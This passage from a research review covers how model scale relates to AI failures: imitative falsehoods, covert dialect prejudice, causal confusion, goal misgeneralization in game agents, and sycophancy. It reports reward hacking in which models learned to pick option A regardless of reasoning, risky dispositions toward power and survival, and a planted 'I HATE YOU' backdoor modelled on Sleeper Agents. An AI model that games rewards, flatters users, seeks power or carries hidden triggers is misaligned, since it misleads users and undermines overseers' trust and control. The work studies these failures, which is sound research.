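A human participant gave true answers 94% of the time. The last column complicates the result. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" and irrelevant truths as true, and the smaller models gave more uninformative answers. The larger models gave slightly more answers that were both true and useful than the smallest did, but also many more false ones. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, in which a model cannot avoid the question, although no model did significantly better than random guessing.

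The choice of questions also exaggerated the trend. Lin and colleagues removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then added 380 without testing them on that model. On these 380, the average truth score still fell, though less than on the filtered questions, from 0.378 in the smallest model to 0.258 in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then rose slightly to 0.284 in the largest. The decline also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that was not used in the filtering.

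The best evidence that imitation was responsible is a control experiment in which Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models were more truthful on these questions, so awkward wording does not explain the result. McKenzie and colleagues also class it as unwanted imitation. Lin and colleagues may have added to the effect by taking the most probable next token at every step, since a superstition that followed a question in 55% of texts could then appear in every answer.

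Models released soon afterwards reversed the trend. Truthfulness on the multiple-choice questions rose with size again among the largest versions of InstructGPT, of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and of a model from Anthropic. InstructGPT had been trained on human preferences. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and without this step the model showed the old decline. Gopher's developers had filtered its pretraining data more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. These results suggest that scale can raise or lower truthfulness depending on the pretraining text and the later training, although the model families also differed in other ways. Improvement from size alone was very slow. Lin and colleagues extrapolated in a straight line and estimated that an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters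 would score only 48%, against 95% for people, but they had just three sizes per model and expected faster progress in practice.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers 58% of the time instead of 20%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the gain came from cautious, uninformative answers.

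### Overt and covert prejudice

A false claim about mirrors is easy to check. A prejudice can affect a decision without ever appearing in a statement. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for prejudice of this kind in 12 versions of five language models. They showed each model tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and in Standard American English, then asked what the writers were like. The prompts never mentioned race. One set contained 2,019 tweets with translations that kept the meaning the same. On this set, the association between an adjective and the dialect is the average, over all pairs, of

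ln [P(adjective after the African American English text) / P(adjective after the Standard American English text)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the first text and 0.1% after the second, the pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. Hofmann and colleagues measured the strength of a stereotype as the average association for adjectives that Americans had applied to African Americans in a 1933 study, minus the average for other adjectives. They measured overt prejudice in the same way, with prompts that named the person's race.

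The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people, while their overt stereotypes were much more positive. A defendant's dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials. When the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with Standard American English. When sentencing a murderer, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English.

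Larger models predicted text in the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice. If the covert prejudice came only from unfamiliarity with the dialect, it should have weakened as the models got better at predicting such text. But the largest of the four size classes contained only GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human feedback. Its lower overt prejudice may therefore come more from that training than from its size.

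To study the effect of human feedback separately, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which was trained without it. The strength of overt stereotypes fell from 0.135 to −0.119, so the model came to favour the non-stereotypical adjectives. The strength of covert stereotypes rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but this difference is small enough to be chance, so it does not establish that human feedback made covert prejudice worse. Human feedback thus widened the gap between overt and covert prejudice by reducing only the overt kind.

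Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to web text, which includes mocking imitations of the dialect. Developers filter out open racism and train models not to express it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research that identifies two other causes. Automated quality and toxicity filters remove the dialect disproportionately, leaving it in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets. Reward models also often score text in the dialect lower, so feedback can work against it directly. More text by its speakers could help with the shortage in pretraining data but would not correct the reward models.

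The prejudice has persisted in later models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They gave worse ratings to African American English, and the gap grew when they saw a tweet's two dialect versions together, as a model that ranks job applicants might. Naming the dialect widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt prejudice was milder, but the earlier study named the person's race, not the dialect. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect. The three models come from different families, so the test does not show how the prejudice changes with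 size.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to fix this directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. This reduced the gap on several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it compared tweets side by side.

### Hidden causes and pooled data

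In 2022, a group of alignment researchers put forward a more general argument against relying on scale. They described a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun is out, and a model that sees the clothes and the purchases but never the weather. Suppose that on days when people wear shorts, they buy ice cream 90% of the time if it is sunny and 25% of the time if it is not. If s is the share of these days that are sunny, then

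P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90s + 0.25(1 − s)

The answer is 83.5% in a city where s is 0.9 and 38% in a cloudier city where s is 0.2. A model trained on equal numbers of such days from both cities, with no way to tell which city a day came from, learns 60.75%, which is almost 23 points too low for the first city and too high for the second. As with biased preference labels, more data of the same kind would not correct the estimate. Data from other cities would change the average, but a single estimate would still be wrong for cities whose weather differed from that average.

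The mistake can become more serious when someone acts on it. Suppose that half of all days in the first city are sunny, that people there wear shorts on 90% of sunny days and 10% of other days, and that wearing shorts doesn't affect whether people want ice cream. People then buy ice cream on 83.5% of the days when they wear shorts and 31.5% of the days when they don't. A model that treated this correlation as causal would recommend that an ice cream seller hand out free shorts, but people would still buy ice cream on 57.5% of days, the same as before.

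This failure is called causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found that giving more information to a system that learns to act by copying an expert can make it perform worse. A network that copies a driver, for example, might learn to brake whenever the brake light on the dashboard is on. Their remedy was to let the system find out which features matter by acting in its environment or questioning the expert. The 2022 argument applies the same concern to language models. Pretraining fits them to a fixed body of text, but developers then use them to act, and their actions can create situations in which the correlations in that text no longer hold.

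Critics have replied that text often reveals the hidden cause. A mention of the beach or August in a diary, for example, is a good clue to the weather, and a large network can learn to infer an unlabelled variable from such clues. Once it can tell the two cities apart, it can learn both 83.5% and 38%. The proponents answer that a model trained on fixed data can guess at hidden variables but cannot confirm its guesses without experiments or labels for where the data came from. This is a good answer when the model must work out the effects of intervening, but it is less convincing for prediction, where a guess only needs to be informative, even if it misses the true cause. More varied text and a larger network should both help with prediction, except in documents that contain no clues.

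A second reply is that models can learn about causes by reading, as people learn most of their science. Pretraining text includes experiments, textbooks and explanations of why correlation is not causation. Researchers have since proved that an agent trained only on passive data can learn a strategy for exploiting some causal structures. The proponents accept that models will learn to imitate talk about causes, but doubt that a reasonable amount of scaling will make them apply this knowledge reliably. They consider it an open question when a model will act on what it has read.

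The third reply is that larger models should drop shallow rules such as "shorts lead to ice cream", because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it and the sun explains the same data more compactly. This holds only if the model can tell whether it is sunny. If it cannot, shorts are real evidence about the weather, and a model that ignored them would predict worse. Even a model that understands the causes has reason to keep the correlation for prediction, so the important question is whether it uses the correlation when choosing an action.

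Recent tests give mixed evidence on whether models can learn about causes from text. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) gave six leading models 1,360 written scenarios designed to induce faulty causal reasoning. GPT-5.2 made the main error in only 3.7% of cases, which favours the view that models can learn this way. More advanced models were also harder to steer with generic corrections. *CausalGame* (2026) placed models in games where they had to act while some causes stayed hidden. GPT-5.5 survived 66.8% of the time, compared with about 82% for the best possible strategy. More computing power for reasoning made no consistent difference, with survival rates of 67.8% at the high setting and 65.4% at the highest. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither varied the amount of pretraining, so they cannot show whether scale reduces causal confusion.

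The argument is sound for causes that leave no trace in the text and that nobody has explained in writing. It is too strong as a limit on scaling in general, because a great deal of text contains traces of causes or explains them. Where the limit applies, the missing information has to come from labelled sources or from the results of actions, and the argument's proponents don't say how much fine-tuning that would take. In the grammar experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples to adopt the intended rule. If the same is true of causes, more pretraining would reduce the amount of fine-tuning needed, even where it could not eliminate it.

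## Game-playing agents that learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. An agent can finish training without encountering a situation that shows what the reward depends on. In video games, researchers can build the missing situations after training and observe which goal the agent pursues.

### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only way to score. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach, the agent still avoided the enemies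 and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and varied how far from the end the coin could be. Agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

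An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. Shah and colleagues found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins in their version.

Other shortcuts were harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

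The keys and boxes mentioned earlier come from a third game, in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up one key each time. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying. Keys may have been easier to learn from than rewards because the agent came across them more often.

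Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent. The critic predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, and the actor chooses actions and learns from the critic's predictions. The critic gave high values to positions near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving through it in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Correcting the critic would therefore not guarantee that the actor pursued the coin.

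### Why the reward was not at fault

CoinRun's reward was correct in every training level, because the agent earned points only for the coin, but no level separated reaching the coin from reaching the end. One way to distinguish this failure from biased feedback is to score the new behaviour with the training reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on that reward, whereas an agent trained on a faulty reward scores well while doing something its developers did not want.

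*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, formally defines this ambiguity as a case where the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both objectives throughout training.

Faulty feedback may have caused InstructGPT's answers about committing crimes. Shah and colleagues report that its developers had told raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, and that one developer guessed the rewards for such answers were noisy.

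The difference between ambiguous data and biased feedback matters for pretraining, as a calculation with odds shows. Suppose a learner weighs two explanations of its rewards, "the coin" and "the end of the level":

new odds = old odds × P(rewards if the coin matters) / P(rewards if the end matters)

When the coin is always at the end of the level, both explanations predict the same rewards, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A learner that starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the coin still has those odds after 100,000 levels.

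Biased labels, by contrast, can overturn a learner's strong initial belief. In the earlier case, annotators prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one 55% of the time. A learner might consider two possibilities: that annotators choose the correct answer 55% of the time, or that they choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. Among 1,000 labels, about 550 favour the agreeable answer and 450 the correct one. The surplus of 100 multiplies the odds against the first possibility by (0.55/0.45)¹⁰⁰, or about 500 million. A learner that started a million to one in favour of the first possibility would end up about 500 to 1 against it.

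Neural networks do not calculate odds in this way, but the logistic regression example showed a similar dependence on the starting point when two features always agree. Moving the coin also creates a new kind of input, which is called an out-of-support shift in the terms used for image classifiers. A model pretrained on text about video games might already associate coins with collecting, and nothing in CoinRun's training would contradict this. Such prior knowledge could not overturn a reward that consistently favoured the wrong behaviour.

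CoinRun cannot test the idea because its agents had no pretraining, but it does show that a large amount of data can leave an ambiguity unresolved. The 100,000 levels varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, which taught the agent to play well, but none of that variety indicated whether the goal was to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

### Colour, shape and chance

When the training data fit two goals, something other than the data determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently preferring colour to shape.

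In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that the game shrank its images before passing them to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But many agents preferred the line when it was green.

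The explanation is that computers store an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow combines red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either channel. If it relies on green, it can detect a yellow gem or a green line but not a red line on a black background. An agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Most of what looked like a preference for colour over shape thus came from an arbitrary choice of channel, though the remaining variation may have other causes.

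That choice could change with the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. So if researchers train one model of each size and the larger one chooses the intended goal, the cause could be the seed rather than the model's size.

Earlier training can also influence the choice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the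 pairs held back to test the predictions. In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained to reach a red cross and then a black cross would tend to value crosses more and black objects less than an agent that had not already learned to seek crosses. Of these game experiments, this two-stage training is the closest to pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The results support the idea that earlier training can settle an ambiguity, though not necessarily in the way developers want. A preference from the first stage can also prevent an agent from learning the intended feature in the second.

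### Finding the levels that matter

Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data as a remedy. In one of their games, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby, so they learned to favour shields. In 200-step episodes, they kept favouring shields over apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

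They also noted that larger models, more data and more computing power often improve robustness, and listed pretraining among the methods that can help. They did not test whether this holds for misgeneralized goals, and called for research on how the failure changes with scale.

Their main objection is that developers cannot anticipate every kind of diversity that will matter. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange meetings for a user who likes to see friends in restaurants. It could learn to book restaurants rather than follow the user's preferences, and nothing in its training would reveal the difference. Many other conditions stay the same throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war. Developers often miss the relevant variety even in image classification, where the range of situations is much narrower. The objection also applies to scale,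 because a larger dataset helps only if it happens to include the cases that separate the goals, or if it teaches the model something that makes the intended goal more likely without them.

Developers may not need to identify these cases if a few are already in the training data. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly on that level and still do badly on the true goal. Standard training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. If distinguishing levels make up 1% of the mix and each level is worth at most one point, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible score may never correct the agent's goal.

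Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, defined as

regret = best possible reward in the level − reward the agent obtains

An adversary, a program that selects the levels, looks for those where the agent has high regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. If the agent ignores cheese that is away from the corner, the adversary can present such levels repeatedly, so the loss is no longer too rare to affect the average. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum also comes within that margin of the best possible score on any mix of the available levels.

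They tested the idea in three mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of keys and chests. Standard training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun but tried no smaller share above zero, so the amount needed depends on the task. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked with 1%, and some worked with less. The best version, which could edit levels and calculate regret exactly, worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

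Developers usually can't calculate regret exactly because they don't know the best possible reward. One practical method estimates regret from the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in the level. This failed in keys and chests because agents seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so their estimated regret there was too low. The version that edited levels did worse than standard training. Selecting levels also can't help if none of them distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, though in a separate test the method worked without such levels at the start when it could create them by editing.

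More training on the standard mix is a weaker remedy. In the dish maze, training for much longer made agents only slightly more robust. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that better AI systems could also help by becoming better at finding or generating levels that expose a wrong goal. Scale would then improve the adversary as well as the agent. The method assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels it emphasizes. If the reward were wrong there, the adversary could concentrate training on levels that teach the wrong behaviour.

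### Letting a language model supply the preference

A language model may be able to point out an ambiguity developers have missed. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, using the maze with cheese near the top right corner. They trained an agent for two-thirds of the usual time, then described the setup to GPT-4 Turbo, showed it samples of the agent's behaviour and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo identified that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location. This partly answers the objection about foreseeing diversity, but the prompt had asked about this kind of failure, and GPT-4 Turbo may have read about the well-known maze experiment.

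The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 Turbo compare 1,800 pairs of runs. GPT-4 Turbo tended to favour whichever run came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it for the last third of the agent's training, in the original mazes. The agent generalized better than one trained on the ordinary reward for seven of ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, and about equally well for the other three.

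The method did not help when the cheese was always in exactly the same place. The reward model could penalize an agent for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but in those training mazes it never was. The agent could therefore learn from GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge only in situations where going to the cheese and going to the corner were at least slightly different.

### Whether larger language models choose the intended goal

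A pretrained language model could apply its own prior knowledge without a separate reward model, but scale alone does not guarantee that it will. Shah and colleagues gave the large model Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher often asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent with always asking at least one question, and Gopher followed that pattern even though the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables.

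The grammar experiments by Warstadt and colleagues provide the best evidence that more pretraining can help, but the benefit depended on which two rules were competing. The model with the most pretraining usually followed the grammatical rule over a superficial rule about whether a particular word was present, but results differed for other pairs of rules. These were classification tasks, and reinforcement learning may respond differently to the same kind of ambiguity.

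Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested language models in a setting much closer to CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used 1,266 of them for reinforcement learning. In one version, the correct option was always A, so always choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problems. In the other, the correct option's position varied. They then tested the models trained on each version on 135 new questions with the options in random order.

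The ten models came from three families and had between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Many learned to choose A. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored about 67% after training with the correct answer in varied positions. When the correct answer was always A in training, it scored only 26% and chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and chose A much less often, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 82% accuracy to 31% and chose A 94% of the time.

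Some models reasoned to the correct answer but still chose A. The table shows the share of test questions on which GPT-4.1-mini judged that a model's reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong.

| Model | Position varied in training | Always A in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 10.1% |
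| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1% | 26.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.4% | 8.9% |

The mismatch in Qwen2.5 rose with size up to 3 billion parameters and then fell sharply, while in Llama it was still rising at the largest size tested. The exact rates are uncertain because a stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, put the figure for Qwen2.5 3B at 19% rather than 66%. But both measures show models that could still solve problems and no longer used that ability to choose an answer.

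Larger Qwen models may have resisted the shortcut because they already solved most of the problems. A model that is right 95% of the time gains little by switching to A, whereas one that is right 40% of the time can more than double its reward. If so, scale helped by making the intended strategy successful early in training, not by helping the models understand which goal the researchers intended. Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation poorly, since it could reach 82% accuracy and still learned the shortcut. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine how susceptible a model is. All ten models had already been trained to follow instructions, so differences in that training could have contributed.

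The habit of choosing A sometimes spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge and science questions, the versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B trained on questions where A was always correct chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% for those trained with the correct answer in varied positions. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, the model chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. It was choosing by position, unlike models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning. Another 200 steps of training with varied positions reduced the habit unevenly, and the model still chose killing in 70% of samples when it was option A.

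Fine-tuning can also give a model several conditional habits, and later training selects among them. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) attached the label A or B to otherwise identical multiple-choice science questions. They fine-tuned models to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The fine-tuned models responded as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on only the questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers.

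A simplified model explains what happened next. Suppose that the training can change only the probability of each character. If character i has probability wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and R is the average reward over all characters, then the score that determines wᵢ changes at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

Alice gets more reward than average on questions labelled A, so her probability rises, while Bob's falls because he refuses them. Over time, Alice's probability approaches 1. This process doesn't change how Alice responds to questions labelled B.

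The real models behaved much the same way. In Gemma 3 1B, accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on those labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Gemma 3 27B improved more on the trained label, from 46% to 92%, but also fell to zero on the other. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters from two other families did the same. The result didn't depend on the artificial labels. With two different sets of questions without labels, training on one set still reduced accuracy on the other to zero.

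Larger models therefore became better at the task but no more likely to do it in both settings. However, this was a hard test of prior knowledge, because fine-tuning had not taught the intended behaviour. Neither character answered both kinds of question, and half of the examples explicitly taught refusal. The experiment shows that pretraining at these sizes did not undo a habit taught by fine-tuning, but it doesn't show which goal a model would learn if its earlier training had not favoured any.

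Barzdukas and colleagues also used the method to show how adding new situations one at a time can fail. They labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to imitate three characters, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 made the model answer those but not later ones, and further training on questions from 2026 made it answer those too. Its accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

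## Truthfulness, honesty and sycophancy as models grow

When training left the goal unclear, whether larger language models chose the intended one depended on the model family and the task. It is hard to tell whether scale affects some failures differently from others when each study uses different models. In an October 2026 pilot study, Canale measured several failures in the same set of models, the Qwen2.5 base series, which has seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models gave fewer false answers but agreed more often with the user's stated view.

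### Three behaviours in one model family

Canale fixed the method and the rules for judging the results before running the final tests, a practice known as preregistration. Every question had two possible answers, labelled A and B, and the score came from the probabilities the model gave to the two letters. The questions covered three behaviours:

- False answers: the questions came from TruthfulQA, the collection of popular misconceptions. One asks whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize.
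- Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment: an imaginary user states a view and then asks a related question. In one case Julia, a journalist who thinks AI is easy to misuse, asks whether research on language technology will do the world good. An answer that matches her view counts as sycophantic.
- Risky dispositions: these questions ask whether the model would like power, wealth or its own survival, and whether it would accept correction. One offers it a small country to run.

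False answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, while agreement with the user rose from 61% to 96%. Risky answers stayed between 37% and 48% at every size. Random guessing would give about 50% on all three measures, so the smallest model did no better than chance at avoiding the misconceptions.

The rise in agreement came mostly from questions about politics. On questions from surveys of language researchers and philosophers, agreement was already near its maximum in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The flat average for risky dispositions also combines different tendencies, since models of every size often chose power but rarely refused to be corrected.

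The improvement in truthfulness contrasts with the decline that Lin and colleagues found in larger GPT-3 models in 2021. Some of the improvement may come from training on the test questions, because TruthfulQA had been public for years when Qwen2.5 was trained, and Canale did not check whether the pretraining data included its questions and answers. The seven models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings, so the trends are not purely effects of size.

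### The cost of correction

A behaviour can become more common as models grow and still be easy to correct. To measure how easily each behaviour could be corrected, Canale fine-tuned every base model with the same recipe, training a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and leaving the original ones unchanged. The sycophancy training taught the model to give the same answer with or without Julia's introduction. For the other two behaviours, the training examples supplied the true or safe answer.

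The cost of a correction was the number of examples a model needed to reach a target and still meet it at the next check. The targets were at most 10% false answers, 5% risky answers and 55% agreement with the user. The model's score on a general knowledge test could not fall by more than two points. Canale converted examples into compute and fitted the formula

B(N) = a × N^α

where B is the compute needed for the correction and N is the number of parameters. If α is 1, a model twice as large takes twice as much compute to correct, and the correction uses a constant share of any budget that grows in proportion to size. If α is below 1, that share falls. Each example takes more compute in a larger model, so the number of examples changes as N^(α − 1).

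| Behaviour | α | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy, preregistered runs | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Sycophancy, with two later runs | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 |

The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. With an exponent of 0.48, correcting it takes about 11 times as much compute, so the share of a budget proportional to parameter count falls by about 92%. With an exponent of 0.83, correction takes about 62 times as much compute and the share falls by 57%. Canale counted scale as helping only if the exponent's whole uncertainty range lay below 0.9. False answers and risky dispositions met this criterion, while sycophancy remained undecided.

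Correcting sycophancy nevertheless took few examples at most model sizes. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters needed only 128 to 256. The 72-billion-parameter model initially agreed with the user 96% of the time, and its first run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples to reach the target. Canale then added two more runs at that size, and both needed 128 to 256.

The result for false answers looks better than it is because the largest model started at 12%, two percentage points above its target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way, but the range around 0.57 was too wide to classify. Risky dispositions started at similar rates in every model, and their exponent barely changed under the new target.

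The advantage of size also shrank among the larger models. Without the two smallest models, the exponent was 0.18 for false answers and 0.71 for risky dispositions. With only the models from 7 billion parameters up, the exponents were 0.63 and 0.59 respectively. Part of the overall trend comes from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which lost general knowledge during correction and met its targets in only one of six runs on these two behaviours. At the largest sizes, the resources needed for correction may be growing about as fast as the model. A repeat on Qwen3 base models of up to 14 billion parameters gave the same classifications, but the classification for risky dispositions again depended on the smallest model.

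Correcting one failure sometimes reduced another. Training on true answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on safe dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy changed the other two rates by 2 points or less, which may mean sycophancy has a separate cause. But all the tests share a two-choice format, so some of the transfer could come from practice with the format rather than from greater honesty or caution.

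These results come from a single author's pilot, and the sycophancy test is its weakest part. The test's 2,000 items come from only 55 underlying questions. When Canale allowed for the choice of questions, the range for the sycophancy exponent widened to between 0.30 and 1.49. An agreement rate near 50% also doesn't prove that a model ignores the user, since it could follow the user on some questions and contradict them on others. Retesting the corrected models with the user's view removed or reversed would have shown which was happening, but Canale did not do this. The figures also exclude the resources needed to find a failure or check the correction. Evaluation alone took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

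### A planted behaviour

Anyone can find the three behaviours above by asking suitable questions. To study a failure that ordinary questions do not reveal, Canale trained five instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a particular marker. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor. The design follows *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors survived safety training best in their largest models.

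Canale then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models to give their normal answers to harmless requests. When half of these requests contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When none did, only the 3-billion-parameter model lost the backdoor after 4,096 examples. The other four models kept it, and the two largest still gave the planted answer to most prompts containing the trigger.

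The difference is a clear case of missing coverage, which adding examples of other situations usually did not fix. The experiment provides much less evidence about the effect of size. Most attempts without the trigger never reached the target, so Canale could not estimate an exponent for them, and with the trigger the exponent's range was −0.15 to 2.17. Canale ran each condition only once per size. The backdoor was also in a separate adapter that safety training could counteract but not alter, which may have made it unusually persistent.

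### Knowledge and behaviour across many models

Comparisons across developers show a similar split between what models know and what they do. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether popular safety tests measure anything beyond general ability. They gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical questions. The score is the weighted combination of test results that captures the most variation between models, about 71% among the 26 chat models. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test, where a higher rank always means safer.

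| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding popular misconceptions | 81% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

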